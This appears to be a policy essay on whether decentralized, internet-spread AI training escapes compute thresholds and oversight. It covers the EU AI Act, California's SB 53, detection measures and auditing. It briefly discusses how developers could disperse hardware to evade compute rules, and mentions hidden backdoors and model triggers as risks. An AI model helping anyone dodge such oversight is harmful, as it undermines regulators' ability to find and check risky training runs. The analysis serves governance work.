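Officials can find large data centers in satellite images and electricity records, and have few owners to watch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Splitting training across sites therefore doesn't hide a company from officials. Firms that rent out chips know how much each customer uses. If they shared this data with the government, nobody could quietly split a run among several providers. The article warns that reinforcement learning may make monitoring harder because it requires less communication between sites.

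Computation means the number of additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Training takes about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and four more to calculate the gradient, so the total is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

For Covenant-72B, this is 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why lawmakers like to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. A developer can estimate it before training, a regulator can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities. The threshold helps regulators choose which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

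Three thresholds matter here:

- 10<sup>23</sup> operations: under European Commission guidelines, a model above this level that can generate language counts as a general-purpose AI model, as EUbusiness reports.
- 10<sup>25</sup> operations: the EU AI Act treats general-purpose models above this level as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the additional duties for such models, which include evaluations, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity.
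- 10<sup>26</sup> operations: California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above this level. They must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

### How far shared projects are from the thresholds

The table applies the formula to four recent runs. Marin is a centralized project included for comparison. Its model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so only those count in the formula.

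| Run | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Share of the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.007% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5% |
| Marin | 23 billion | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 25% |

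Orion-100B has the most parameters of the three models trained over the internet, but its training used about 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B's. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the training run as a two-day demonstration that used 48 rented GPUs and was not yet open to untrusted contributors.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. Training computation for these decentralized models had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold a year, and Epoch AI calculated that it would close in about five and a half years.

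Published figures suggest much slower growth since then. The largest earlier run that Lidin and colleagues list for comparison, Psyche Consilience, used about 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so Covenant-72B raised the record only 1.7-fold. 20-fold growth would have taken the record to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> by the end of 2026. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now several thousandfold.

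One later run might have used more computation than Covenant-72B. Dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that Bittensor's Teutonic subnet held from June to August 2026, after Covenant AI left the network. Anyone could train the current best model further, using any data and hardware. If the result predicted text better by a set margin, it became the new best model. This happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. The final model has only 8.6 billion parameters but scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. Contributors would have had to train it on about 9.3 trillion tokens in total to match Covenant-72B's computation. The organizers didn't prescribe how long anyone trained, and the published description doesn't report the total computation.

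Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but unlikely this decade, mainly because projects would struggle to assemble enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, which is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only a fifth of California's threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so this is only a rough guide to what volunteers could achieve.

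Decentralized training also gets less out of each operation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which spreading a run over eight groups of machines was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Extrapolating to 10,000 groups, it estimates that a run would need six times as much computation as a centralized one to reach the same performance. A model trained this way with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be about as good as a centralized one trained with 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A threshold based only on operations would therefore overstate the decentralized model's capability.

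### Finding a run that someone wants to hide

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were easy to find because their organizers publicized them, but a developer who wanted to avoid regulation would keep its training run secret. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to show that a well-funded developer could exceed current thresholds with hardware spread across many smaller sites. The table shows Rahman's ratings of possible countermeasures. These are one researcher's judgments, since no government has tried the measures against such a run.

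| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Cluster rules that count memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
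| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands or goes out of service. It would be particularly useful against dispersed training, which needs more chips than training in a data center to achieve the same result.

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the answer. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Most existing chips can't answer such challenges, however, and will remain in use for years. To locate those chips, a government would have to rely on sales records and inspections.

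Cluster rules require owners to register any group of connected chips above a certain size. Rahman builds on a proposed international agreement that would set the limit at the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That limit would miss sites whose chips are slower but have a lot of memory, which determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman therefore recommends requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Rahman estimates that counting memory would force someone evading the rules to operate about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would add about 50% to the cost of a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

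The proposed limit would have required every Covenant-72B contributor to register, because eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, going by Rahman's figures for chips of the same generation. The individual gaming and workstation cards behind most of Pluralis-8B would have been far below the limit. An authority could have learned about that run only from Pluralis or its contributors.

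Investigators could use financial records to look for the hardware purchases behind a large training run. Banks already watch for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could check AI chip orders for the same pattern. A frontier-scale run would require hundreds of millions of dollars or more in hardware, which would be hard for a private buyer to conceal.

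Whistleblower programs become more useful as the number of sites grows, because more people have to buy, install and repair the machines. Rahman suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. A bill that the US Senate has passed would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Rahman wants a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. Such a program would do little against a foreign government that trains a model in secret, since the people involved would risk far more than their jobs by reporting it.

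Inspectors could then visit suspected sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one site may help inspectors find the others. But a training run can continue after losing a few machines, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

Cloud companies could help by verifying their customers' identities. Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is progressing too slowly. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers can connect their chips but not how many they need.

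### Who counts as the developer

Even after finding the machines, a government must work out who has to comply with the law. The EU AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually either the coordinator or the whole group, depending partly on their contracts. A website that only hosts the model's files does not become its provider.

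A group of hospitals can name the responsible party in their agreement. Covenant AI would probably count as the provider of Covenant-72B because it prepared the data, ran the final fine-tuning and published the model. At 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the model is above the EU's lower threshold, though exemptions for free and open-source models might spare the company some duties.

SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much computation to qualify. If a successor qualified, the word "initiated" would let California hold the organizer responsible even though strangers did the computing. The word "trained" might also cover the contributors, which could discourage people from joining.

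Other parts of the law fit a network less well:

- Revenue. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have extra duties. A network can train a large model without any participant earning that much. *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates as parties under common control, which strangers in a network are not.
- Incident reports. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In a network, a contributor may notice the incident first and have no duty to tell the organizer.
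- Whistleblowers. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who disclose information to the authorities, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A contributor who discovers that the organizer is hiding a backdoor is probably not an employee.

Teutonic-I shows that a government could find out who is responsible for a model and still learn very little about how it was trained. Its organizers, including Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, started the contest, chose which checkpoint to publish and put their names on the technical report, so a regulator would know whom to ask. But the contestants chose their own training data, and the published description does not identify those data or document any safety training.

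The contest also makes the computation hard to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU AI Act counts all computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A regulator would need figures from the contestants behind every winning version up to the published one. It would also have to decide whether to count the roughly 2,000 failed attempts.

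### Regulating developers by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such questions make computation a poor trigger for regulation even when a single company trains the model. Developers often restart failed runs, for example, and it isn't obvious whether the lost computation should count. Small models can also perform very well if they have more time to reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.

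They propose regulating the organization instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The rules would apply to all the developer's risky activities, including how it guards against insiders and uses models internally. A company couldn't avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one.

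This approach suits the leading companies but would miss today's decentralized projects. Cruz estimates that the machines each Covenant-72B contributor needed rent for about $50 an hour. With an average of 16.9 accepted contributors over about 80 days of training, computing for the whole run would have cost around $1.6 million. If 1,000 unrelated contributors each spent $2 million, the project would spend $2 billion in total, but each contributor would still be far below the limit. Lawmakers could count everything that a project's participants spend on one model and assign the duties to its organizer, but this would again require the project to have an organizer.

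Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their proposal may not be enough if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, and that they have no very good answer to this. They favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and think restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Decentralized projects currently produce models well behind the frontier, so rules triggered by spending or computation would not reliably cover them. A rule based on tested abilities, such as how well a model can break into computer systems, would apply regardless of who trained the model, but someone would still have to run the tests before release.

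### Inspectors need someone to let them in

Several of the newest safety measures are agreements with individual companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

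Two of these companies have also let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names four organizations that work within agreed limits and publish their own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

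All of this depends on the companies' consent. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement when they narrowed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Covenant AI or Pluralis could have signed similar agreements and opened their own systems to auditors, but they could not have given anyone access to the contributors' machines, where most of the computing took place. A network with no organizer would have nobody to sign such an agreement.

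Such projects could still offer several things:

- A legal body. The participants could set up a foundation that signs commitments, reports incidents, pays fines and employs whoever runs the validator.
- Conditions of entry. Contributors could agree to audits of their machines and give their identities to an auditor, who would keep them from the public and the other contributors.
- Open records. Evaluators could test every checkpoint of a run like Covenant-72B as it appeared, without asking permission, and nobody could redact their reports.
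- Required approval. The software could stop accepting updates at set points until independent evaluators had signed the test results. Covenant-72B took about 5,500 rounds, so a stop every 500 rounds would have meant 11 checks.

Open records would give the public more information than the companies' agreements do, but they don't cover private decisions. An OpenAI employee may learn that managers ignored a warning, but Covenant-72B's updates contain only numbers. Participants could also remove an approval requirement from their software, just as they could remove a shared stop order.

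Permissionless projects would find the conditions of entry hardest to accept, because they exist to let people join without anyone's approval. They could compromise by letting anyone contribute small amounts of computing power anonymously and requiring larger contributors to identify themselves. They would then have to prevent large contributors from posing as many small ones.

### Whether decentralization spreads power

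Supporters of decentralized AI accept some loss of oversight because they worry about a few companies controlling AI. Kryś and colleagues write that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. But the researchers expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because these companies can adopt any useful method that decentralized projects invent and can buy far more chips.

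How widely a project spreads power also depends on who can afford to join. At $50 an hour, taking part in the whole Covenant-72B run would have cost a contributor nearly $100,000. Cruz writes that "almost no one can join" on such terms. Pipeline training is much more accessible. A single GPU of the kind used for Orion-100B rents for about $1.25 an hour, and Pluralis trained an earlier 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

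People who own some of the machines don't necessarily have a say in the rules. In a dispute reported by The Block, Covenant AI's founder claimed that one man controlled Bittensor despite its many participants.

A project can also be open without being decentralized. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that a foundation supported by donating computing power. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and people could follow the run live. Its developers also publicly predicted the finished model's score on a standard test. The run was due to use about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. A regulator with questions about the run could contact a named organization. But a project that relies on a donor for its chips may be unable to continue if the donor loses interest.

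Decentralization has a clearer advantage when the data can't be moved, because even a responsible centralized developer can't offer training that leaves data in place. Kryś and colleagues point out that far more data are held privately than are on the public web, and that owners who won't give their data to an AI company might still train on them locally. Countries could also work together on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad.

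Suppose hospitals in three countries train a model this way, with a coordinator in one of the countries. Each health authority can inspect the records in its own country, but only one has legal power over the coordinator. The other two might not learn about an attack unless the coordinator told them. The updates also cross borders, so the hospitals need to protect them well enough that they don't leak patients' data. The three governments could agree in advance on an evaluator with full access to the coordinator, and each could promise to search its own hospitals' records whenever that evaluator finds a suspicious trigger.
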